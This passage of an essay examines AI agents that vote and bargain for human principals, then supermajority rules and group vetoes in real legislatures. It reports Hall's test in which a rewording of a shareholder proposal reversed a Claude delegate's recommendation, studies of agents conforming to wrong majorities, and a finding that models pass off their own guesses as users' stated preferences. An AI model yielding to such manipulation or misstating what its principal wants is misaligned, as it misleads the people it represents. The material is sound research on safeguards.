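Agents may bargain before they vote, and some will gain more from it than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran 5,947 simulated deliberations. In each, five agents representing invented people divided a budget among four AI policy priorities, and a separate agent drafted the result. The study measured each person's influence as the overlap between their preferred budget and the final one.

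Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the preferred figures. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models and Mistral Large the least. Relying on logic rather than personal stories made no difference.

The table gives rough effect sizes from a second run of 6,000 deliberations, with agents running on five Gemini models. The first row compares the final budget with the budgets of groups in which the person had no agent. The rows on message length and cooperation extend the measured effect over the full range of instructions.

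| Comparison | Added overlap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating preferred figures | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

A long-winded agent thus gained about half as much again as its principal got from being represented. Exaggerating the figures worked no better than stating them honestly, which is mildly reassuring for voting rules that count how strongly voters feel. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets to even out influence, but nobody has yet tested their effect on the results.

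They also had 746 Americans try three processes: discussing a budget directly with four AI agents, being represented by an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. Participants rated the first two about equally fair, and most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one participant felt the agent had been "steamrolled". These are ratings of the process, and people can be satisfied with an agent that won them very little.

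### Swaying an agent through the proposal

The person who writes a proposal controls the wording that everyone else's agents read. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall described his views on corporate governance to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it about a contested shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended the vote he would have cast, for the same reasons he had. Hall then altered the proposal's text without changing what it asked the company to do, and Claude reversed its recommendation. It took him about ten minutes to work out how to do this.

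Hall also instructed a model to imitate ISS, a large firm that advises shareholders on votes. The model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals and was harder to sway, but Hall still flipped its answer on one. Small changes to his instructions also noticeably changed how often it agreed with ISS. This was one person's informal test, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, and newer models may be more resistant. The risk is greatest for a permanent minority if the majority drafts most of the proposals, because the minority's agents would then mostly read text written by their opponents.

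### Agents on the same model

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between their forecasting errors. A group of n agents whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents, so ten of these agents are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to 2.2. Condorcet's argument for majority voting and Penrose's square-root rule both assume independent voters, and neither works well when errors are this correlated.

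Agreement among agents is dangerous when it comes from shared errors about what their principals want. Agreement alone does not prove such errors, since principals with the same interests should have agents that vote the same way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also points out that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and the choice of baseline is debatable.

When agents share errors, a safeguard can fail less often, but its failures are harder to detect. Suppose all 64 supporters' agents vote correctly and each of the 36 objectors' agents has a 5% chance of voting wrongly. If the errors are independent, there is about a 27% chance of three or more, which is enough for the proposal to pass. If all 36 agents err together, the proposal passes only 5% of the time, but the vote is then 100 to 0 and the record contains no sign that anyone objected. The same error is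 also likely to recur on every similar proposal, so the minority could lose repeatedly on the subject it cares about most.

Agents that react alike to the same information can also leave their principals worse off. In the traffic experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents running on the same model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. When they received a tip naming the less crowded road, the average trip took 64 minutes. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip sent about 96% of them onto one road and raised the average to 95 minutes. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so the delays fell on whoever had a similar agent. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*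 (2026) likewise found that language models were much better than people at choosing the same action and much worse at choosing different ones.

### Yielding to the majority

An agent that hears how others intend to vote may change its own vote. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another, even if the groups were arbitrary colours. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the basic rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

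People in comparable experiments conform more, about 32% of the time, but a single ally who gives the right answer cuts this to 5.5%. The models did not respond to an ally from the majority's group. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from another, conformity rose to 21.4%. A single dissenter may therefore do little to help other agents in a minority hold their position.

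Larger effects appear when an agent consults others before deciding. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one representative agent the opinions of five peers, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but accuracy collapsed with three. A single misleading peer also did more damage when it wrote more. The models tested were fairly small or old.

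However, not every change of answer is conformity. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any peers' answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agents saw what their peers had chosen. Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

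Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared groups of three agents with human groups on a logic puzzle. The agents followed majorities more than the humans did and settled on an answer earlier. On three other kinds of problem, when only one agent began with the best answer, the group chose that answer 25% to 48% of the time. On the logic puzzle, human groups failed to benefit from a lone correct member at least as often as the agent groups did.

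All these experiments used questions with right answers, where deferring to others can be sensible. An agent has much less reason to defer on what its principal wants, and there is less evidence on whether it does. Anthis and colleagues cite one earlier study in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own views during debate. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so a stated consensus can exaggerate agreement. A simple precaution would be to have each agent record its vote before seeing any others and get its principal's approval before changing it.

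### Remedies

If a principal directly tells an agent how to vote, for example to oppose any cut to its computing budget, the agent can avoid much of the guesswork of inferring preferences from a profile. But instructions never cover everything, and *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognise when stated preferences leave a question open. They pick an answer and present it as the user's own.

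An agent should therefore ask or abstain when its instructions don't cover a proposal, although abstaining is not always safe. If four of the 36 objectors' agents abstain, 64 of the 96 votes cast are in favour. That is exactly two thirds, so a two-thirds rule would pass the proposal if it counted only votes cast, but would still block it if it counted all 100 principals.

Ratification, in which the principal confirms the agent's vote before it counts, catches mistakes that instructions don't prevent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system that links each prediction to interview evidence, which would make such checks easier because a principal could see what the agent relied on. But ratification takes time, and principals use agents because they do not want to study every proposal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that people who trust their digital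 stand-ins may stop trying to understand the issues. If principals approve everything without reading it, ratification delays decisions and catches few mistakes.

A collective could save effort by asking for confirmation only when a few votes would change the result. A recorded vote of 68 to 32 would require confirmation, since two reversals would defeat the proposal. But this check would miss the worst failure, in which a shared model causes all the minority's agents to vote with the majority and the result looks unanimous.

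A choice of models gives principals some protection against that. Hall recommends offering models with different political leanings instead of one that is supposedly neutral. This protection is limited because errors are also correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that switching providers does not restore diversity if the models share the same biases. Choice can also create inequality, because some models win more for their principals in discussion, and a minority with less money may end up with the weaker ones.

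Group-level audits address the problem that Qi and colleagues found, which doesn't show up in overall accuracy. An auditor would ask some principals how they would have voted, compare their answers with their agents' votes, and report the net error for each group. This is difficult when groups are small. If 15% of agents' votes are wrong, a check of 30 principals on one proposal has a margin of error of about 13 points, too wide to detect a lean of 10 points. Checking ten proposals would narrow the margin to about 4 points if the errors were independent, but it would narrow less if the same errors recurred.

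The auditor also needs to know who belongs to the minority, so it should be independent of the majority. Of the four remedies, only an audit would reveal a consistent bias against a group whose members have not noticed it. An audit finds the error only after agents have cast some wrong votes, so it protects the minority only if the collective can reopen the decisions those votes affected.

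## Supermajority thresholds

The 36 objectors in the last section's example could stop a proposal because it needed at least two thirds of all 100 votes. This is a supermajority rule, meaning that it requires a larger share of votes than a simple majority. It is the simplest protection to set up, since nobody has to specify who the minority is or what it stands to lose. If a proposal falls short of the threshold, the status quo continues.

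Every threshold implies a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a proposal. With 100 voters, a two-thirds threshold requires 67 votes, so 34 voters can block. A three-quarters threshold requires 75 votes, so 26 can block. A permanent minority smaller than the blocking minority still needs other voters to join it to stop a proposal.

### A share of what?

The threshold can apply to the votes cast or to all members. In the second case, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the running example, A has 60 members, B has 30 and the 10 members of C abstain. A therefore has two-thirds of the votes cast but only 60% of all members, so it would reach a two-thirds threshold only in the first case.

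| Rule | Votes in favour | Result | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 60 of 90 | All ten pass | −480 | +120 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 60 of 90 | All ten pass | −480 | +120 |
| Two thirds of all principals | 60 of 100 | All ten fail | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds of all principals, with seven of C voting for A's proposals | 67 of 100 | All ten pass | −480 | +120 |

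A's 60 votes are exactly two thirds of the 90 cast, so a rule requiring more than two thirds would reverse the result in the second row. A two-thirds rule counted over all principals protects B completely, but it also blocks the seven proposals that would have raised the total. It treats a proposal that gives B a loss of 30 the same as one that gives B a loss of 90.

B's protection also depends on C. With 30 members, B is four short of a blocking minority, and C's members don't care about the outcome, so A may be able to win over seven of them with a small favour. B could also offer them favours, and should be willing to offer more than A on the high-stakes proposals, but A would offer more on the ordinary ones. If both sides could make offers, the result might be the best total of 210, but C would receive the favours, and a minority with nothing to offer would lose as before.

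Some rules count support in two ways and set a threshold for each. British Columbia's 2005 referendum on a new voting system required 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. The proposal won in 77 of 79 districts but failed with 57.7% of the vote, as Schwartzberg recounts in *Counting the Many*.

If the threshold is a share of all principals, an offline agent counts as a vote against. When turnout is low, such a rule can block every proposal even when nobody objects. Using a share of votes cast avoids this, but a minority whose agents miss a vote then loses its protection.

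### How high to set the threshold

Buchanan and Tullock gave the standard account of how high to set a voting threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They considered one person choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. That person faces external costs, the harm from decisions that others push through, and decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall as the threshold rises, and reach zero at unanimity because the person can then block anything harmful. Decision costs rise with the threshold, and do so steeply near unanimity because each of the last few voters can demand something in return for agreeing. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

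Suppose, for illustration, that external costs are a(1 − q)² and decision costs are bq², where q is the required share of votes. The sum is lowest at q = a/(a + b). If a is twice b, the best threshold is two thirds. If agents halve decision costs, it rises to four fifths. Lower decision costs, if agents achieve them, would therefore justify more protection for minorities. The model gives no special status to a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock thought different kinds of decisions deserved different thresholds, with the highest for those that could harm people most.

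The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that the model leaves out the harm people suffer when a change they need fails to pass, which a high threshold makes more likely. His 1969 argument, which Michael Taylor proved in the same year, became the Rae-Taylor theorem. The theorem supports simple majority rule if it is as bad for a wanted change to fail as for an unwanted one to pass.

In an example with five voters, each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. A voter always gets their preferred outcome when they are decisive, and gets it half the time otherwise.

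- Under majority rule, a voter is decisive if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. The chance of getting the preferred outcome is 69%.
- If four of five must agree, a voter is decisive in 4 of 16 cases, and the chance falls to 63%.
- Under unanimity, a voter is decisive in 1 of 16 cases, and the chance is 53%.

The theorem requires equal odds, which a permanent minority does not have, and it also requires that each opponent of a proposal lose as much as each supporter gains. If each opponent loses s times as much as each supporter gains, total welfare is highest when a proposal passes only if its share of the votes exceeds s/(1 + s). This threshold is one half when s is 1, two thirds when s is 2, and three quarters when s is 3.

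In the running example, s is 1 for the seven ordinary proposals and 3 for the other three. If ordinary proposals needed a simple majority of votes cast and high-stakes ones needed three quarters, the collective would pass the seven and block the three, giving the best total, 210. This is a good argument for varying thresholds by subject. But someone has to sort the proposals, and if A does that by majority vote, it will classify few of them as high-stakes.

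### Preventing cycles

Supermajority thresholds can also prevent voting cycles, a purpose unrelated to protecting minorities. Suppose a third of the principals rank three plans in the order X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Whatever plan the group adopts, a majority wants to replace it. Agents that can propose and vote in milliseconds could repeat this cycle many times a minute.

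A high enough threshold prevents cycles. In a cycle of m options, a voter with a consistent ranking can support at most m − 1 of the m steps. Average support for a step is therefore at most (m − 1)/m, and if the threshold is higher than that, at least one step fails. Preventing cycles this way requires a threshold of more than two thirds with three options and more than 90% with ten.

The economist Joseph Greenberg proved a related bound in 1979 for choices that vary continuously, such as how to divide a budget. Suppose the choice has d dimensions and every voter likes a mixture of any two plans at least as much as the worse of the two. Then some plan is unbeatable whenever the threshold exceeds d/(d + 1), which is one half for one dimension, two thirds for two and three quarters for three. When 100 principals divide a fixed budget among themselves, 99 of the shares can vary freely, so this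 guarantee requires a threshold above 99%, which means unanimity.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a much lower figure in 1988. They showed that the plan preferred by the average voter cannot lose if the threshold is above 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, where d is the number of dimensions on which plans differ. This is about 56% for two dimensions and never exceeds 63.2%, so a 64% rule is always enough. Their result requires a very large electorate in which everyone prefers plans closer to a personal ideal. The ideals must also be spread smoothly around one peak, without separate camps (formally, their density must be concave).

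A permanent minority is a separate camp, so a collective that has one fails the last condition. Such a collective may also have no cycles to prevent. In the running example, A's 60 members agree on everything and win every vote, so the outcome is stable under simple majority rule. Some instability would help B, because it might then win some votes.

### Who benefits from the status quo

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues against supermajorities. If majorities shift, a group that loses a vote can later break up the winning coalition by offering some of its members a better deal, and a higher threshold makes such deals harder.

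In one of his examples, eight voters are split among three preferred policies, which form the corners of a triangle. Three voters prefer a, three prefer b and two prefer c. Under majority rule, five votes are enough, so any two groups can form a majority and all three have equal bargaining power. If the threshold rises to six, only the a and b groups together can pass anything, and the smallest group loses all its influence. At seven, every group can block, so any policy inside the triangle stays in place once adopted, however badly it suits one of the groups.

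McGann also proves more generally that raising the threshold enlarges the set of outcomes that a given voter cannot overturn by joining a coalition, so the worst outcome the voter might get stuck with never improves and may get worse. Someone who doesn't know what the status quo will be, and wants to avoid the worst, should therefore choose majority rule. He adds that several countries known for consensus politics, including the Netherlands and Sweden, pass ordinary laws by simple majority in parliaments elected by proportional representation. A party there that refuses to compromise risks being left out of the next coalition, a risk it could safely ignore if it had a veto.

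The status quo can also change without a vote. A supermajority rule makes the text of a law hard to change, but the law's effects depend on technology and habits. An allocation of 1,000 computing hours may be generous one year and useless the next, and the principals who lose from the change would need two thirds of the votes to adjust the allocation.

Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules partly on grounds of equality, because they give more weight to the judgement of people who favour the status quo. She argues that this bias rarely has a good justification outside a few cases such as juries. Electors and assemblies first used these rules to escape the demands of unanimity, notably in papal elections, and only later thought of them as protection against majorities. In her view they are too crude for that purpose, because a threshold protects powerful minorities as well as vulnerable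 ones. She also gives a counterexample. In 2008, 52.3% of California's voters took away a right to same-sex marriage that the state's supreme court had recognised, and a higher threshold would have stopped them.

These objections are much weaker when the minority is permanent. McGann's argument depends on shifting majorities, and he accepts the political scientist Robert Dahl's view that a single cohesive majority will not normally exist. In the running example, one does. B has no coalition to join, so a higher threshold takes no opportunity away from it. The threshold can keep a bad status quo in place, but B could not have changed it by majority vote either.

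The danger is greatest for a minority that has, or might later find, enough allies for a majority but not for two thirds. Black Americans were in this position for decades. The House of Representatives passed anti-lynching bills in 1922 and 1937, and southern senators filibustered both. Choosing a threshold therefore requires predicting whether the majority will ever split. This is difficult to predict for agents, because principals can change their instructions overnight, and a minority that looks permanent in its first hundred votes may find allies in the next hundred.

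### Delay in the US Senate

The southern senators could do this because the Senate cannot vote on a bill while debate continues. Since 1917, a supermajority has been able to end debate through a procedure called cloture. The threshold was at first two thirds of those voting, and since 1975 it has been three fifths of all senators for bills, normally 60 of 100. Any 41 senators can therefore block most bills, but not tax and spending bills that follow a special budget procedure.

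Senators filed 39 cloture motions in 1975–76 and 336 in 2021–22. The threshold for bills was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. Polarisation between the parties probably explains much of it, and many of the later motions concerned nominations, for which a simple majority was enough by then. A threshold that causes few problems while people seldom use it can cause serious problems when an organised group uses it every time. Agents don't tire of objecting, so a collective of agents should expect heavy use from the start.

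Keith Krehbiel tried to measure the effect of supermajority thresholds on policy in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He arranged members of Congress from left to right and identified the senator whose vote is needed to end debate (cloture) and the member whose vote is needed to override a president's veto. Policies between these two cannot change. He tracked how this range changed with the membership after each election and found that Congress passed fewer major laws when the range grew. Because the rules stayed fixed and only the members changed, his test cannot fully separate the effect of the cloture rule from that of the veto, or either from the effect of the public mood that produced the election result.

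The US Senate's 2013 rule change provides a cleaner comparison. In the three weeks before 21 November, a minority blocked three of President Obama's nominees to the federal appeals court in Washington. On that day, 52 senators voted to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, and by mid-January the Senate had confirmed all three. Because the senators and nominees were the same, the supermajority threshold had clearly prevented the earlier confirmations. The case is weaker evidence about bills, which the two sides can amend until enough senators agree.

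It also shows how fragile the protection was, since a simple majority removed it in an afternoon. Vermeule, in *The Force of Majority Rule*, revives the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen's argument that on major questions a clear and lasting majority gets its way whatever the formal rules are. Rules that protect minorities survive best where the majority is not paying attention. This is discouraging for a permanent minority among agents, because the majority's agents can watch every vote with almost no effort and will notice each time the threshold defeats them.

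### Late budgets in California

California's constitution long required two thirds of each house of the legislature to pass a budget. Between 1980 and 2010 the state had a signed budget by 1 July, the start of its financial year, in only about one year in three. The 2010 budget was 100 days late. In November 2010 voters approved Proposition 25, which lowered the threshold for budgets to a simple majority. Governors signed every budget from 2011 to 2025 before 1 July.

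Other changes at about the same time may have contributed to this striking improvement. Proposition 25 also stopped legislators' pay for each day a budget was late. A Democratic governor replaced a Republican in January 2011, giving one party control of both the governorship and the legislature. The economy also slowly recovered. Legislators have since learned to pass a basic budget by the deadline and settle many details afterwards, so they agree on less by then than the on-time budgets suggest.

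Events in 2011 help separate the threshold's effect from these other causes. Governor Jerry Brown wanted to extend some temporary taxes. The extension still required two thirds of the legislature, and he could not get the few Republican votes he needed. The same legislature, facing the same deficit, passed a budget on time by simple majority. This comparison holds the economy and party control constant, though raising taxes is also harder than passing a budget for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

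A supermajority threshold gives bargaining power to the last voter needed, who may not be the one with the most to lose. Under the old rule, the Republican senator Abel Maldonado supplied a deciding vote for a budget deal in February 2009, and in return the legislature put a new system of primary elections on the ballot. The minority did gain something, but it is doubtful that this counts as protection, because Maldonado obtained an electoral change he favoured that had little to do with shielding anyone from harm in the budget.

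Evidence on how supermajority rules affect policy, as opposed to how much they delay decisions, comes mainly from taxes. Schwartzberg counts sixteen American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes. Simply comparing them with other states would be misleading, because states may adopt the rule when their legislatures like to raise taxes. In 2000 the economist Brian Knight addressed this problem by following states over time and by using differences in how hard each state's constitution is to amend, which affect whether a state adopts the rule but should not affect taxes directly. He found that the requirement lowered taxes. This benefited taxpayers who wanted lower taxes but presumably hurt people who relied on public services, so the finding does not show that the rule protected a minority in need of protection.

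### Qualified majorities in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, decides most legislation by qualified majority. A proposal from the European Commission passes if at least 55% of the states, currently 15 of 27, support it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstentions do not count as support.

Two kinds of minority can therefore block a proposal. Any 13 states can, even the 13 smallest, which together have about a tenth of the population. States with more than 35% of the population can also block it, but only if there are at least four of them. Without that minimum, Germany, France and Italy could block proposals by themselves, because together they have about 47% of the population. Agents could use a similar design for a shared computing cluster, with one threshold for the number of principals, another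 for their contributions, and a minimum number of objectors so that a few large contributors could not block every proposal.

Governments in the EU Council use formal votes sparingly. They usually negotiate until nearly everyone can accept a text, partly because a state in the majority today may need allies tomorrow. Before its referendum on leaving the EU, the United Kingdom was the member outvoted most often. Simon Hix and colleagues found that it was on the losing side in about 12% of recorded votes from 2009 to 2015, up from under 3% in the preceding five years. Even the most isolated member was therefore on the winning side most of the time. But the figures omit proposals that never reached a vote, and they count a minor regulation the same as one that mattered greatly to Britain. It is also hard to tell how much of the consensus comes from the voting threshold and how much from ministers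 meeting repeatedly.

Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) studied how long several thousand European Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995 took to become law. Proposals that a qualified majority could pass went through faster than those that needed unanimity, even after accounting for the European Parliament's role and the type of law. But the treaties reserve unanimity for the most sensitive subjects, which would take longer under any rule. The study supports lowering a threshold from unanimity to a supermajority, but it doesn't address whether a simple majority would be faster still.

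### How temporary winners entrench themselves in Hungary

In all these cases, the worry is that a minority can block too much. A supermajority rule has another weakness. If one side reaches the threshold, it can pass laws that its successors cannot repeal after it loses an election.

Hungary's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the members of parliament present to pass or amend what it calls cardinal laws, and a two-thirds vote of all members to change the constitution itself. Fewer subjects required a two-thirds vote before 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats. Levitsky and Ziblatt describe how it used this majority to impose a new constitution, pack the Constitutional Court and rewrite the electoral and media laws to its own advantage.

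Hungary's new constitution contained more than 50 references to cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority, including on ordinary subjects such as taxes, pensions and family policy. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) warned that this would let a two-thirds majority lock in its preferences and make later elections less meaningful. The commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, accepted such thresholds for core rights, judicial guarantees and parliament's own procedures, but not for policies that change with governments. Fidesz passed several hundred cardinal laws over the years, according to Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026).

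In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won another two-thirds majority, taking 141 of the 199 seats with 53% of the vote (Brussels Signal, *Magyar bars Orban return with eight year limit on prime ministers*, 2026). With an ordinary majority, the new government would have inherited policies it could not change. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, puts Tisza's vote share at 54% and notes that Fidesz had won almost the same combination of votes and seats in 2022.

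| Election | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Main opponent's votes | Main opponent's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Fidesz won) | 54% | 67.8% | 37% | 28% |
| 2026 (Tisza won) | 54% | 70% | 38% | 26% |

In both years the main opponent won 37% or 38% of the vote, which would have been enough to block any cardinal law in a proportional parliament, but it won too few seats to do so. The threshold failed to protect these minorities because it applied to seats, and the electoral system gave them a smaller share of seats than of votes. Collectives whose agents elect a committee should therefore check that a third of the principals can reliably win a third of its seats, or apply the threshold to the principals directly.

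On 13 July 2026 Hungary's parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). Among other changes, the amendment shortened the list of cardinal laws, which then covered around 35 areas. Gizińska's *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* (2026) lists tax policy, state assets and sales of farmland among the subjects that a simple majority can now decide. Molnár reports that the government justified the cut by saying the old list needlessly restricted democratic majorities of less than two thirds. Voting rights and the Constitutional Court's operation stayed on the list.

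The cut was partly a concession, since Tisza had two thirds and did not need it. Future governments with smaller majorities will benefit, whichever party leads them. But the cut also removed protections that a future opposition may want. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee welcomed the change for taxes, pensions and land, but questioned it for the freedom of information authority, the central bank and the State Audit Office. This distinction is useful for agents, because bodies that check the majority need more protection from it than policies on which principals merely disagree.

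The new government also added supermajority requirements while it was cutting others back. According to CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), the amendment created an office to recover misused public assets. Parliament will elect the office's leaders to six-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and a cardinal law will set its detailed rules. Another provision bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, which by Gizińska's count will exclude 22 of Fidesz's 52 members. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to strike down several provisions, including this one, but the court held that it could not review their substance (Verfassungsblog, August 2026).

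Tisza could write a whole new constitution alone, though it has promised a broad process and a referendum (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026, *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*). It also plans a more proportional electoral law that would make two-thirds majorities rarer (Tüske, 2026, *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*). That law would restore the blocking minority, but it would also make anything Tisza had already written into the constitution much harder to undo.

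Hungary is a single case, and no statistical study separates the effect of the two-thirds rule from the effects of Orbán's aims or the electoral system. The parliament of 1994 to 1998 offers a partial comparison. A coalition of Socialists and Free Democrats held 72% of the seats, enough to impose a constitution, but it agreed that four fifths of parliament would have to approve the rules for drafting one. So the two-thirds threshold lets winners entrench themselves but does not make them do so. Fidesz was able to repeal the four-fifths requirement with a two-thirds vote in 2010 because repealing it did not itself require four fifths.

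The same thing could happen much faster in a collective of agents. The principals who join first may hold two thirds of the votes for a week, or someone may borrow that many votes for a few seconds, as Beanstalk's attacker did. If the first principals reserve a generous share of the computing budget for themselves and require a two-thirds vote to change it, latecomers could grow to 60% of the members and still be unable to revise it. Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest requiring approval by two successive parliaments as one way to protect basic rules. Similarly, a collective of agents could require a second vote some months later, after new principals have joined, before any rule that needs two thirds to repeal takes effect.

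## Group vetoes

In the running example, group B has 30 members and would need 34 votes to stop a proposal under a two-thirds rule. A group veto gives a defined group the right to block decisions, whatever its size. It can protect minorities too small to block a proposal under any workable threshold, but it also lets a few people stop everyone else. Its effects depend heavily on its design, and most vetoes that states have tried had few limits.

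### Kinds of veto

*The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) distinguishes corporate vetoes, which belong to groups named in a constitution, from liberal vetoes, which belong to anyone who gathers enough votes or signatures. A corporate veto excludes everyone outside the named groups, while a liberal veto adapts when membership changes but may require more votes or signatures than a small group can gather. In North Macedonia, some laws need a majority among the representatives of all minority communities combined. Ethnic Albanians are the largest of these communities, so the smaller ones cannot block such a law without Albanian support. If B and C shared a veto on the same terms, C would have no protection of its own.

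A group's veto can be restrictive, applying only to listed subjects, or permissive, applying to any subject. North Macedonia has a restrictive veto that covers subjects such as language, education and local boundaries. A collective could also limit how many times a group can use its veto, though this is rare.

An absolute veto blocks a proposal, while a suspensive veto only delays it. Since 1949, the British House of Lords has been able to delay most bills for about a year but not block them. Belgium's alarm-bell procedure, which the next section covers, is also suspensive.

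Few countries give their main groups vetoes over each other. In *Mutual veto and power-sharing*, Ram and Strøm (2014) found these vetoes mostly in diverse societies that are more developed than the world average. The evidence therefore comes from a few unusual cases.

### How vetoes shrink the set of possible changes

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of vetoes in the 1990s. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The theory predicts that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their goals diverge.

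Suppose several groups must agree on what share of a computing cluster's hours to reserve for urgent jobs. The status quo is 50%, and each group accepts any share that is closer to its ideal than 50% is. A group whose ideal is 70% therefore accepts anything between 50% and 90%.

| Ideals of the veto players | Changes that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| 70% | Between 50% and 90% |
| 70%, 60% | Between 50% and 70% |
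| 70%, 60%, 55% | Between 50% and 60% |
| 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% | Between 50% and 60% |
| 70%, 60%, 45% | None |

Adding a veto player can shrink the set of acceptable changes but never enlarge it. The player at 65% makes no difference, because it accepts every change that the others all accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and because of it, counting veto players can overstate the obstacles to change. In the last row, one group wants a lower share and the others want a higher one, so the status quo stays in place however much any of them dislikes it. With two issues, each group accepts the points inside a circle around its ideal, and the possible changes are the points where all the circles overlap.

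The theory identifies which changes are possible but not which one the group will choose. The choice depends partly on who makes the proposals, which a later section covers. The example also leaves out deals in which one group accepts a change it dislikes in return for something else, which can greatly change the effect of a veto.

### Unlimited and limited vetoes

If B used an unlimited veto on all ten proposals in the running example, the total would be 0. This assumes A cannot compensate B. A gains 60 from an ordinary proposal and B loses 30, so A could pay B between 30 and 60 to let it pass. B loses 90 from a high-stakes proposal, more than A gains, so no payment would satisfy both. With payments, the seven ordinary proposals pass and the total is 210. B needs 210 in payments to break even but can demand up to 420. Agents that bargain quickly may strike more of these deals than people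 do. But B has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and if its agents demand too much, proposals that both sides could have accepted will fail.

Limiting B to three vetoes gives the same total without any payments. B uses them on the three proposals that would harm it most and lets the other seven pass. Nobody has to measure B's losses, because B shows which ones matter most by what it vetoes.

| Rule | Proposals that pass | Group A | Group B | Total |
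|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | All ten | +600 | −480 | +120 |
| Unlimited veto, no payments | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three vetoes | Seven ordinary | +420 | −210 | +210 |
| Three vetoes, after three decoys | All ten | +600 | −480 | +120 |

The last row shows how A could defeat the limit by adding three decoy proposals. The decoys don't benefit A, but each member of B would lose 4 points if they passed. If B vetoes the decoys, it has no vetoes left, so the other ten proposals pass and it loses 480, as it would have under majority rule. If B saves its vetoes for the high-stakes proposals, the decoys pass and it loses 570, so it does better to veto the decoys.

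Letting B veto 30% of all proposals would not help, because three decoys bring the total to 13 proposals, and 30% of 13 still allows only three vetoes. Limiting the number of proposals works better. If A can make only ten, each decoy replaces an ordinary proposal worth 60 to A and allows a high-stakes one, also worth 60, to pass, so A gains nothing. Such a limit matters more for agents than for legislators, since an agent can write a hundred plausible decoys in minutes.

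A delaying veto does not change the result if A still wants all ten proposals after the delay. It helps B only if waiting harms A, or if A's principals use the time to reconsider. Time to reconsider may be valuable among agents, because a two-day delay would let people review a decision that their agents made in seconds.

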